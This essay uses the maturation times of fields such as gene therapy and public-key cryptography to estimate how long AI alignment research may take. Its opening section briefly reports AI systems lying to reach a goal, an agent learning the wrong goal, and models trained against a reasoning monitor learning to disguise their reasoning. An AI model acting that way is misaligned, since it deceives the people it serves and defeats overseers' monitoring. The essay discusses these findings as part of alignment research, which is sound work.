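# How long new scientific and engineering fields took to mature, and what that suggests for AI alignment

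## The argument from the history of other fields to alignment

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody knows how long this research will take. One way to estimate it is to look at how long other fields, such as cryptography or molecular biology, took to get from their founding to dependable practical results. People who reason this way tend to estimate that alignment will take decades, and many of them also think very capable AI could come sooner than that.

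### Alignment and its agendas

The problem comes from how developers make modern AI. Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules, and they can trace why it behaves as it does. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training. Developers supply data, score the outputs, and let an automatic procedure adjust up to trillions of numerical parameters until the scores improve, but the system can end up scoring well for the wrong reason.

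*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes an agent (a program that chooses actions) that researchers trained to get through obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand edge. A stronger agent with the same habit would have reached the edge more efficiently but still ignored the coin. Going right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which habit the agent had learned.

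CSIS, another Washington think tank, published *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which gives examples of such failures ranging from the trivial to the serious. In one, a chatbot misses the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash; in another, a model lies because lying helps it towards a goal. The paper adds that the researchers who provoke the worst behaviour in experiments can neither fully explain it nor confidently prevent it. Alignment is therefore some distance from reliable practice, the stage at which ordinary practitioners get dependable results by following written methods and have a track record to show for it. Below, a field is mature when it reaches that stage, unless the text names another milestone.

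An alignment agenda is a sustained programme of alignment research with its own method and goal. Agendas differ a good deal in how soon anyone could use their results. Some researchers try to catch cheating by monitoring the reasoning that current models write out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that such monitoring already helps, though training a model against the monitor can teach it to disguise its reasoning. Other researchers work on agent foundations, which aims to build a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems that would also cover machines nobody has built yet. The argument from history mainly concerns this slower kind of work.

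### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose someone has to guess whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), which takes the example from the book *Superforecasting*, recommends starting with the share of American households that own one, about 62 percent, and only then adjusting for whatever is special about the Renzettis. That share is a base rate, which Beck defines in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* as a measure of how common a trait is in a group, or how often an event has happened over some period. The group, here American households, is called the reference class.

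The same method works for durations. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once led a team writing a school textbook on judgment for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would still take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about comparable teams. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

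Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. His case for the method is more general. He argues that a forecaster can use a well-chosen reference class to find roughly where the answer lies, and may discover that a plan drawn up from the inside is nowhere near it. Two details of the story matter for alignment. First, Fox guessed about two years even though he already knew about the other teams. Second, his answer about those teams included a failure rate as well as a duration, and someone who studies only the fields that matured can't learn how often fields fail to mature.

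Choosing the class is the hard part. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out that forecasters must decide which past events count as similar before they can have a base rate, and that there is no clear way to judge that decision. American households are an obvious class for the Renzettis, but so are households in their city, or households with small children, and the percentages would differ. Alignment is harder to place because it has something in common with safety engineering, with computer security (where the thing under study may work against the people studying it) and, in its more theoretical parts, with mathematics. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests classes for AI forecasts as different as the industrial revolution, biological evolution and mRNA vaccines, and asks only that they be meaningfully analogous to what is being forecast.

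In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised comparing the statistics of several reference classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do. He offered this as a guess at what Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in such forecasting, would say.

### The argument in five steps

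With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows. Each step rests on its own kind of evidence.

1. **New scientific and engineering fields usually take decades to mature.** The evidence consists of histories of single fields (cryptography, computer security, safety engineering, molecular biology, bioethics), comparisons of many fields at once, and statistics on the lag between a piece of research and its use.
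2. **Alignment is a new field.** This depends on the year from which one counts, and on what alignment researchers have produced so far and how much work it took them.
3. **So alignment will probably take decades to mature.** The inference holds only if alignment keeps to the usual pace. What wars and crises did to the pace of earlier research bears on that, and so does the question of whether AI systems that do research can shorten the wait.
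4. **Advanced AI, of the kind that would need mature alignment methods, may come sooner.** The evidence here is forecasts of AI progress.
5. **So alignment agendas that pay off slowly may finish too late.** To apply this to a particular agenda, one has to compare the years it still needs with those forecasts.

In symbols, let *F* be the year in which alignment began, *T* its maturation time and *A* the year in which advanced AI arrives. The field matures too late if

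*F* + *T* > *A*.

All three quantities are uncertain, and a ten-year error in *F* skews the conclusion as much as a ten-year error in *T*. The rules for dating a field therefore matter more than they might seem to.

The argument also changes subject between the third step and its conclusion in the fifth, from a whole field to agendas within it. An agenda may produce something useful long before its field matures, or may fail even though the field eventually succeeds. A base rate for fields therefore gives only indirect guidance on any one agenda.

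### Geoffrey Miller's version

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who worked on neural networks and autonomous agents in the 1990s, made most of this argument in an online comment in the early 2020s. He was replying to an alignment researcher who had complained that talented newcomers each pursued a new direction, so adding people did little to speed up existing work. Miller thought this was normal for a new field.

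Miller's explanation is generational. The founders' striking and original ideas attract gifted young people, who at first work within the founders' framework, filling in details and patching the models where they fit badly. Serious criticism of the founders, and any common ground between their separate visions, comes later from a younger generation, once the first enthusiasm has passed. Miller put this delay at 20 to 30 years or more. He estimated that a new and intellectually demanding field takes at least 30 to 40 years to get from its founding to what he called normal science.

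The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for the phase in which researchers share basic theories, methods and model solutions, and work on puzzles they expect those methods to solve. Before that phase, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and the field as a whole rarely makes progress.

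Miller applied his figure to alignment, which was then perhaps 10 to 15 years old, depending on the starting date. He concluded that the field would need at least another 25 to 35 years to reach even modest maturity and practical use. He could think of no historical case of anyone speeding this process up, and he saw the pace as part of the social psychology of research, which would mean that money and urgency could do little to change it.

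Miller's subtraction does not quite work. A field that needs 30 to 40 years and has already had 10 to 15 has 15 to 30 left. A remainder of 25 to 35 would fit a field about five years old. Miller gave both ranges as minimums, so the longer wait does not contradict his premises, but on their own they support a minimum of 15 years, not 25. He said the figures fit what he had observed of new academic fields, but he did not list any. They are an informed impression, much like Fox's recollection of other textbook teams, except that Fox had particular teams in mind.

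The claim that nobody can hurry a field depends on criticism having to wait for people who did not grow up under the founders. If it does, hiring ten times as many researchers in one year produces ten times as many followers but brings criticism no sooner. Kuhn's account includes no such wait. For him, the early period of quarrelling schools ends when one school solves their shared problems so impressively that it wins over the others' adherents, which could take a generation or only a few years. Miller uses "normal science" loosely, since he counts a healthy supply of criticism among the signs of maturity, whereas Kuhn's normal scientists do not try to refute their guiding theories. Kuhn's definition also does not require that anyone outside the field can rely on its results, so a field may reach normal science and reliable practice decades apart.

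### Other lessons from the same history

The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares fields by person-years (one person's full-time work for a year) rather than calendar years. Its rough estimates, made with the help of AI models, are that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about two centuries, and that the work leading up to and through the Apollo moon landings took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years over 69 years. By these estimates, Apollo took more than a hundred times as much work but only about a third of the time. If alignment resembles Apollo, more effort can considerably shorten the time it needs, which weakens the third step of the argument.

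The essay also gives an opposing example. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, has been open for 55 years, but by the essay's estimate people have spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it. Few people are able to work on it, it seems to need a new idea, and money would not obviously help. People who think alignment is this type of problem have more reason to accept something like Miller's fixed pace, though on their view the obstacle may be the problem itself rather than the habits of research communities.

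A different objection is that the chance to learn from mistakes matters more than the number of years. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of astronomers, who survived being wrong about the Earth's place until Galileo's telescope supplied evidence against their consensus. It predicts that with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human abilities, the first decisive evidence of a mistake will kill everyone. It argues that humanity could probably manage with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would probably go wrong even with three hundred years if it could not test its theories on such systems. On this view, a base rate drawn from other fields is too optimistic even when the dates are right, because those fields matured partly through failures that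 people survived. The strength of this objection depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems that fail harmlessly, as the agent with the coin did.

### Why the answer matters for choosing research

Alignment funders and researchers have to choose between foundational work that may take decades and work that could help within a few years. The time each takes to mature affects its chance of succeeding before advanced AI arrives. In an invented example, a slow agenda has a 60 percent chance of success if it gets 25 years, and a fast one has a 10 percent chance if it gets four. If there is a 90 percent probability that advanced AI is more than four years away, the fast agenda has a 9 percent chance of succeeding in time (0.9 × 0.1). The slow agenda matches that only if there is at least a 15 percent probability that advanced AI is more than 25 years away (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09).

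If the history of other fields supported 15 years for the slow agenda instead of 25, the agenda would be a better bet, even with the same method and the same forecasts, because advanced AI is more likely to be over 15 years away than over 25. This calculation leaves out partial results, which could favour either side. An unfinished theory may be useless, or it may be what the practical researchers were missing.

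Expectations about time already affect what people in the field do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety researchers who avoid writing formal papers because papers take too long. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains in the article that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) to take off within two years want to act at once and see writing as standing around.

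The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had placed its hopes in mathematical approaches such as decision theory. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, it now seems to focus less on the mathematics and more on persuading people to pause AI development, so that researchers have time to solve the problem. Advocating a pause is a third option for someone who accepts the argument from history. A pause would keep slow research agendas useful, which they would not be if AI development kept its present pace.

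## How to date the founding and the maturity of a field

A field's maturation time is the gap between two dates, and people can reasonably disagree about both. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *How long does biomedical research take?* when they timed health measures from research to widespread use in Britain. For smoking, they counted 26 years from the first evidence that it causes illness to a ban on television advertising, but 54 years from the same evidence to a wider advertising ban. They counted 39 years from the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread bans. They concede that the choice of starting point is "to some extent arbitrary".

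To fix this, they chose the markers before counting. They started with nearly 200 candidates and kept 11, preferring events that had a clear date, that helped explain the delay, and that anyone could look up. The same preferences make sense for dating whole fields.

### Five milestones

Each milestone here has a test that should lead two people, working separately from public documents, to roughly the same year.

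1. *First deliberate work:* the earliest dated document or experiment in which someone pursues the field's aim or sets out a plan for pursuing it. A passing suggestion does not count.
2. *Founding result:* the earliest published result that a separate group repeated or built on within five years, and that later reviews treat as a basis for what followed.
3. *Self-sustaining field* (a term from a study comparing many fields): the first year in which more than half of the field's people and money would remain if its founders, their research groups and its largest funder all left.
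4. *First useful product:* the first time people outside the research community use a result because they want what it does. Where products need a regulator's approval, this is the first approval, and the regulator has to be named.
5. *Reliable practice:* the first year in which a published method exists, teams with no tie to its inventors follow it, and at least five years of published results show an acceptable failure rate. The two people must settle what "acceptable" means before they look at the results.

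The five-year periods and the figure of one-half are conventions, and other values would work if they were the same for every field. The tests for a self-sustaining field and for reliable practice are the hardest to apply because they need figures on money, staff and failures that many fields never published.

### Gene therapy as a worked example

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus as the carrier. The field's usual starting date is March 1972, when Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin published *Gene therapy for human genetic disease?* They wanted research to continue but opposed trying gene therapy on people for the foreseeable future, because nobody knew enough about how cells regulate genes or what the side effects would be.

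Others had the idea before them. The review *Gene Therapy for Bone Engineering* credits Edward Tatum, who speculated in 1966 that viruses could carry new genes into defective cells, and Joshua Lederberg, who defended a similar idea in the Washington Post a year later. As the review describes them, these were suggestions without a plan of work, so they fail the test. According to the National Academies' *Human Gene Therapy* (1986), the American researcher Stanfield Rogers tried the idea on patients in the early 1970s. He infected three German girls with a virus that he hoped would supply the gene for an enzyme they lacked, but it did not help them. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* gives the date as 1974 and the number of patients as two. The earlier date is easier to believe, because Friedmann and Roblin were already objecting to "any further attempts" in March 1972.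 The first deliberate work therefore dates from 1972 at the latest.

A good candidate for gene therapy's founding result is the use of modified retroviruses to put working genes into the bone marrow of mice, which *Prospects for human gene therapy* (1984) reviews. The National Academies then expected human trials to begin in 1986. The first approved trial began in 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health (High, 2020, *Turning genes into medicines*). Its two patients were girls with ADA-SCID, an inherited disease that leaves children almost without an immune system. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, one improved moderately and the other did not.

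In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a metabolic disorder, died four days after researchers gave him a corrective gene. *Gene therapy* attributes his death to a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. In trials for an immune deficiency, 5 of 20 patients developed leukaemia. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* explains that the new gene had landed next to a gene that can cause cancer. Research funding fell sharply, and *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* reports no steady rise in the number of trials worldwide between 1999 and 2015.

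China approved the first gene therapy, Gendicine, for head and neck cancer in October 2003 (*Development and Clinical Translation of Approved Gene Therapy Products for Genetic Disorders*). A similar viral treatment failed to win US approval in 2008 (*Expert consensus on the clinical application of recombinant adenovirus human p53*). Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012 for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. The United States approved its first in August 2017. This was Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment made from the patient's own cells (Bio-IT World, *FDA Approval Brings First Gene Therapy To The United States*, 2017).

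The date when the field became self-sustaining is harder to determine. High describes Glybera's launch as a disappointment but credits its approval with helping to prompt a surge in investment and new companies, which suggests a date after 2012. However, researchers kept running trials when funding was scarce, and a full breakdown of who paid for those trials might support an earlier date.

Reliable practice in gene therapy looks further off. The field has written methods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted guidance specific to gene therapy in 2018, finalised it in 2020 and is still adding to it. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes a new approval framework for treatments tailored to small groups of patients. The field's track record is weaker than its guidance. In November 2026 Novartis disclosed that nine people had developed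 tumours after receiving Zolgensma, its treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, which the United States approved in 2019. *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma* (Gardner, 2026) reports evidence that in two of these people the carrier virus had inserted itself into the patient's DNA. The FDA (2026) is investigating. The therapy may turn out not to have caused the cancers, or the rate may be one that patients would accept. Until that is settled, gene therapy is best treated as a censored case, meaning that it has not yet reached the milestone and we know only a minimum for its maturation time.

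Counted in years, the choice of milestones gives these answers:

| Counting from | First approval in China (2003) | First approval in Europe (2012) | First approval in the US (2017) | Reliable practice (not reached by 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedmann and Roblin's article (1972) | 31 | 40 | 45 | at least 54 |
| Working genes in mouse bone marrow (by 1984) | 19 | 28 | 33 | at least 42 |
| First approved human trial (1990) | 13 | 22 | 27 | at least 36 |

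The shortest interval is 13 years and the longest is at least 54. Geoffrey Miller's estimate of 30 to 40 years for a new field fits gene therapy well if one counts from 1972 to the Chinese or the European approval. It is too long if one counts from 1990 to any of the three approvals, and much too short if one counts from 1972 to reliable practice. A forecaster who already has a number in mind can therefore probably find a pair of milestones to match it. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing the pair first and then using it for every field, including alignment.

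### Three traps

Historians choose a field's founders after they know whether the field succeeded. In the early years of gene therapy, several prominent scientists rejected its whole rationale, and had they been right, few people would now remember the 1972 article. A celebrated paper may also appear long after the research it depends on began. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied the research behind new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. They plotted the running total of publications on each drug's biological target, fitted an S-shaped curve, and took the point where growth accelerated most as the start. For the drugs they could compare, that start came on average 12 years before the publication that another team had identified as the key discovery. By this measure, for instance, research on the protein behind cystic fibrosis began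 in 1976, although scientists didn't discover the protein until the mid-1980s.

A mismatch of that size can distort a forecast for alignment, where proposed starting dates already vary. If a forecaster measures older fields from their celebrated papers but alignment from the first isolated speculation about it, the typical duration will be too short and the starting year too early. Both errors make the predicted date of maturity too early. The publication curve doesn't solve this problem for a young field, because nobody can fit the whole S-curve until growth has slowed.

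Earlier work may also be secret or forgotten. British government researchers discovered public-key cryptography in secret before academics published the idea in 1976. An estimate of how long ideas take to develop has to include such work, but an estimate of how long an open community of researchers needs can leave it out, because that community could not see it. It is safest to count from the public date and give the earlier one alongside it.

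The third mistake is to date a field's maturity from its first success. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. He rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis in 2012. On a recent trip in San Francisco, a Waymo car left him somewhere other than his house, and more than 20 minutes with customer support did not fix the problem. Treating the freeway demonstration as the point of maturity would give a date decades too early. Brooks thinks getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

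### Knowledge and practice mature at different times

In her slides for *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses bridges to show how far apart theory and practice can be. She describes Roman builders as working by trial, failure and repair, with little theory, yet their construction methods lasted until the 19th century. Good theories of forces and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700, but Shaw dates the formal analysis of a whole bridge to about 1850. The Dee Bridge disaster happened between those dates, in 1847. A historian who judged the field by its theory could reasonably date its maturity about 150 years earlier than one who judged it by the safety of railway bridges.

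Gene therapy for ADA-SCID, the disease in the 1990 trial, shows the same gap. In the early trials, patients had no lasting improvement without other treatment. *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies* attributes the turning point to two changes in procedure. Doctors first gave mild chemotherapy to make room for the corrected cells, and they withheld the enzyme injections that had been reducing those cells' advantage over uncorrected cells. In October 2025, Booth, Masiuk and colleagues (2025) reported long-term results for a newer version and judged it curative. UCLA Health's *Gene therapy delivers lasting immune protection in children with rare disorder* reports that it worked in 59 of 62 children, but it did not yet have FDA approval. Donald Kohn, the senior researcher, thought the clinical evidence was strong enough but expected approval to take another two to three years,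 because the team still had to show that it could manufacture the treatment to commercial standards. Europe had approved a different gene therapy for the disease in 2016.

Miller took Kuhn's normal science as his end point. That is a milestone in knowledge, but the argument about alignment depends on when people can put the knowledge into practice. Practice can come before knowledge, as it did for the Romans, but people then find a method's limits by exceeding them.

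### What sociologists count

Historians and sociologists of science usually recognise a new discipline by its institutions: its own journals and conferences, a professional society, textbooks, and university degrees. These are convenient markers because most have a founding date that anyone can check. There is less agreement on what a discipline is. Hammarfelt (2020), in *Discipline*, remarks that people often use the word without defining it well.

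Some researchers instead map who works with whom, linking any two people who have written a paper together. In a very young field, these links form many small, separate groups. At some point most of the groups join into one large connected group. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) finds this change in nine fields that otherwise grew quite differently, and *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron, 2018) reports it in many more, using over 189,000 articles. The change can come late and suddenly. *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (Anderson, 2016) uses thirty years of data on physics education research, which studies how people learn physics, and finds that the field remained a loose collection of individuals until it joined up in the mid-2000s.

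Two people with the same set of articles can compute the same year for this change, so it is a useful substitute when nobody has the figures for the self-sustaining test. It doesn't prove that a field is self-sustaining, because a well-connected field may still get all its money from one funder.

None of these markers shows whether a field's methods work. *Social Dynamics of Science* (2012) presents a computer model in which simulated scholars choose collaborators, and groups of scholars split and merge. The model contains no discoveries, yet it reproduces several real patterns in how disciplines, authors and publications are related. So a field could presumably develop a normal social structure while learning very little.

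Software is a less artificial case. Two NATO conferences in 1968 and 1969 spread the phrase "software engineering", which Shaw calls an "aspiration, not description". Textbooks, conferences and degrees followed. Almost fifty years later, Shaw was still asking whether software was engineering yet. Shaw cited as evidence against this a $1.6 billion payout by Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly and 378 data leaks in the United States in 2016. Degrees are a particularly poor guide to ordinary practice in software. In a 2015 survey of programmers that Shaw cites, 41.8 percent said they were self-taught, and only 37.7 percent had a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related subject.

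## Cryptography from 1976 to trusted standards

Public-key cryptography is a good case for measuring how long a field takes to mature because its main results have exact dates. Its designers also work against intelligent opponents, as alignment researchers may have to.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which they usually sent by courier or registered mail. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key opens it. The public key contains enough information to work out the private one, so the method is secure only if that calculation would take too long to be practical.

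### A secret beginning and a public one

James Ellis at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea first. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret. Then he found a wartime Bell Telephone report in which the recipient of a call hides the speaker's voice by adding noise to the line, and subtracts the noise afterwards. In 1970 he proved that written messages could be protected in a similar way, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another two months later. GCHQ did not disclose any of this until 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile.

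GCHQ gained little from its head start. In a December 1977 paper quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis wrote that the technique had only just reached the phase of "being considered for possible applications". Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British did not see it as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and that they did not think of digital signatures. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with the armed forces' trouble managing their keys.

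The public history starts with *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which showed how two strangers could agree on a key over a tapped line. Each raises a public number to a secret power, sends the remainder after division by a large prime, and raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so that both get the same result. Diffie and Hellman had only suggestions for full public-key encryption, a problem they called "still largely open". *Some Quotes* cites one early reviewer who "was unconvinced". Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman's answer to the problem, RSA, appeared as an MIT memo in April 1977. They built directly on the 1976 article, so it meets the test for a founding result as well as for the first deliberate public work.

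### How RSA works and what it leaks

To make an RSA key, the recipient multiplies two primes, say 3 × 11 = 33, and publishes the product *n* with an exponent *e*, here 3. A sender encrypts a message *m* by computing *m*³ and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Message 2 becomes 8. The recipient knows the primes and can therefore find a second exponent *d* that reverses the step. It has to satisfy

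*e* × *d* ≡ 1 (mod (3 − 1)(11 − 1)),

which means that 3*d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, so *d* = 7. And 8⁷ is 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

Now suppose the message answers a yes-or-no question, and everyone knows that 2 means yes and 3 means no. An eavesdropper who sees 8 can work out the answer without the private key, which she could not find in a full-sized system. She encrypts both possible answers with the public key, gets 8 and 27, and knows that the answer was yes. Longer primes do not help, because there are still only two possible messages.

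Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, mentioned that anyone could test guessed messages by encrypting them, but assumed there would be far too many to try. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, had also noticed that an enemy could encrypt as many messages as he liked, but thought this would not help the enemy decode the next message.

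The sender could prevent this leak by using randomness, encrypting a random even number for yes and a random odd number for no. The eavesdropper can still try every number when *n* = 33, but not when *n* is full-sized. In 1988 four cryptographers proved that determining whether an RSA-encrypted message is even or odd is as hard as recovering the whole message.

### Knapsacks and the definition of security

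Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an early rival to RSA on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers on a given list add up to a given total. The general problem belongs to a class that mathematicians believe to be hard, but Diffie and Hellman had warned in 1976 that this covers only the worst cases and doesn't show that any particular list is hard. Merkle and Hellman's private key was an easy list, in which each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, and they disguised it with multiplication to make the public key. In 1982 Shamir confirmed the warning by finding a fast way through the disguise, and Ernest Brickell broke a strengthened version two years later.

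Serious criticism of cryptography's founders took about five years to appear and came from one of them, probably because cryptographers earn reputations by breaking each other's work. This counts against Geoffrey Miller's view that such criticism takes 20 to 30 years.

The knapsack attacks exposed secret messages outright. The yes-or-no leak is subtler, since the eavesdropper learns the vote without breaking anything that RSA's inventors had promised to protect. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a definition that covers both. In an equivalent form it is a game. The attacker chooses two messages, the defender encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

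|P(correct guess) − ½|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. Against plain RSA the attacker wins every time by encrypting both messages and comparing. The same is true of any public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message in the same way.

Until someone wrote this down, a good track record could not justify much trust. RSA's users could have pointed to years in which nobody had factored a large *n*, but that record would not have revealed the leak.

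### From a definition to everyday use

Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that met their definition, but it turned each bit of the message into a number as long as *n*, so a message could grow a thousandfold. Practical schemes had no proof that they met the definition until 1993, when Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed a compromise. They treated a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles data into a short string, as if its outputs were random. With that idealisation they could prove efficient schemes secure, and in 1994 they published OAEP, a way of mixing randomness into a message before RSA encrypts it.

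Companies adopted RSA without waiting for security proofs. Lotus Notes, an office program, had used it since 1989. In 1995 the browser company Netscape released SSL, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. SSL used an older method of adding randomness that had no security proof. Each message had to begin with two fixed bytes, followed by random ones, and many servers returned an error when a decrypted message did not begin correctly.

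In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to read encrypted traffic using a server's error messages. RSA lets anyone multiply a hidden message without knowing what it is. Suppose a toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so that 2 becomes 8. An attacker who intercepts the 8 can multiply it by 3³ = 27 to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. That is the encryption of 6, three times the hidden 2. In Bleichenbacher's attack, the attacker sends the server many such multiples. Each time the server returns no error, the attacker learns that the multiplied message lies within a certain range, and after roughly a million attempts only one message fits.

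Goldwasser and Micali's original definition of security covers an attacker who only listens. By 1991 other theorists had defined security against attackers who can get messages of their choice decrypted, and by 1994 the field had a better encryption method. After the 1998 attack, programmers patched the servers but kept the old published format, even though the fault was in the format itself. In 2017 researchers found that sites including Facebook were still vulnerable to a variant of the attack.

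The government standard for ordinary encryption, in which both sides hold the same key, was developed more openly. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST invited anyone to submit a design to replace a 1970s cipher whose key had become too short. Fifteen teams entered, and for three years they and outsiders publicly tried to break the entries. NIST chose a Belgian design and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. The full cipher remains unbroken twenty-five years later. The attack in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) works on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling.

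SSL's successor, TLS, adopted a similar procedure only with version 1.3, published in 2018. Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe wrote in 2016 that engineers had released earlier versions and patched them as others broke them, but invited academics to attack the drafts of 1.3 before release. The new version dropped RSA encryption of keys, 20 years after Bleichenbacher's attack, and relies on Diffie and Hellman's key agreement.

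### The quarrel over security proofs

A security proof in this field works by reduction, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring, that experts have failed to solve. Williamson had already accepted this kind of dependence in the early days at GCHQ. He wrote in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that the security of his method required that no one discover a good algorithm, "but any method of encryption must depend upon something of this sort".

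In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that such proofs often guarantee less than their name suggests. Some contain mistakes. In 2001, Victor Shoup found that the proof for OAEP, published seven years earlier, did not establish the claimed security. Standards bodies had already adopted the scheme. Other proofs are too loose to guarantee much at the key sizes people use. For example, if solving the hard problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the reduction turns any attack into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long, the proof rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, which a laptop can run in minutes. A proof also covers only the attacker in its definition, and real attackers may measure a chip's timing or power use.

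The theorist Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, an essay that accused the pair of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding what theory had contributed over the previous 25 years. A more practical defence is that a correct proof lets attackers concentrate on one problem that many schemes share, instead of studying every scheme afresh. The OAEP episode also supports the defenders to some extent, because within months other researchers proved, by a looser argument, that the scheme was secure when used with RSA.

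The history above supports both sides. Bleichenbacher broke a format that had no proof, as Shamir had broken the knapsack, and OAEP survived the failure of its first proof. But the critics' objection to loose proofs still holds, and it limits how much waiting time a proof can save, because people still have to attack the scheme at the key sizes used in practice.

### The lattice clock

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody had built, would break both RSA and the Diffie-Hellman method. Lattices offered a possible basis for replacements. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the grid point nearest to a given position appears to be hard even for quantum computers.

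In 1996 Miklós Ajtai removed the weakness that Diffie and Hellman had seen in knapsacks. He proved that anyone who could solve randomly chosen cases of one lattice problem could also solve the worst cases of another. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced learning with errors, or LWE, which became the usual basis for lattice-based encryption. In LWE, someone publishes many equations in the same secret numbers, each slightly wrong. Without the errors, a student could solve the equations by elimination, but each step of elimination combines the errors until they hide the answer.

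Plain LWE needs large keys. Designers shrink them by taking the equations from a repeating algebraic pattern, which gives a structured lattice. The smallest public key of ML-KEM, the structured scheme NIST later chose, is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 bytes for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured rival.

NIST opened its search for post-quantum standards in 2016, modeling it on the AES competition, and accepted 69 first-round entries. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists five public conferences held before the first standards appeared. NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* dates those three standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, to August 2024.

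The competition also removed candidates that had looked sound. SIKE used maps between elliptic curves, and its core idea dated from 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it for another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered its secret keys in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997. Specialists had studied the idea for eleven years without finding the attack. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

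### Whether the second cycle was faster

The answer depends on which milestone ends the count.

| End point | Public-key cryptography, from Diffie and Hellman (1976) | Lattice cryptography, from Ajtai (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| First US government standard | 18 years (signatures, 1994) | 28 years (2024) |
| Default in widely used software | 19 years (SSL, 1995) | 26 years (OpenSSH, 2022) |
| Encryption standard with a published security proof | 22 years (OAEP, 1998) | 28 years (ML-KEM, 2024) |
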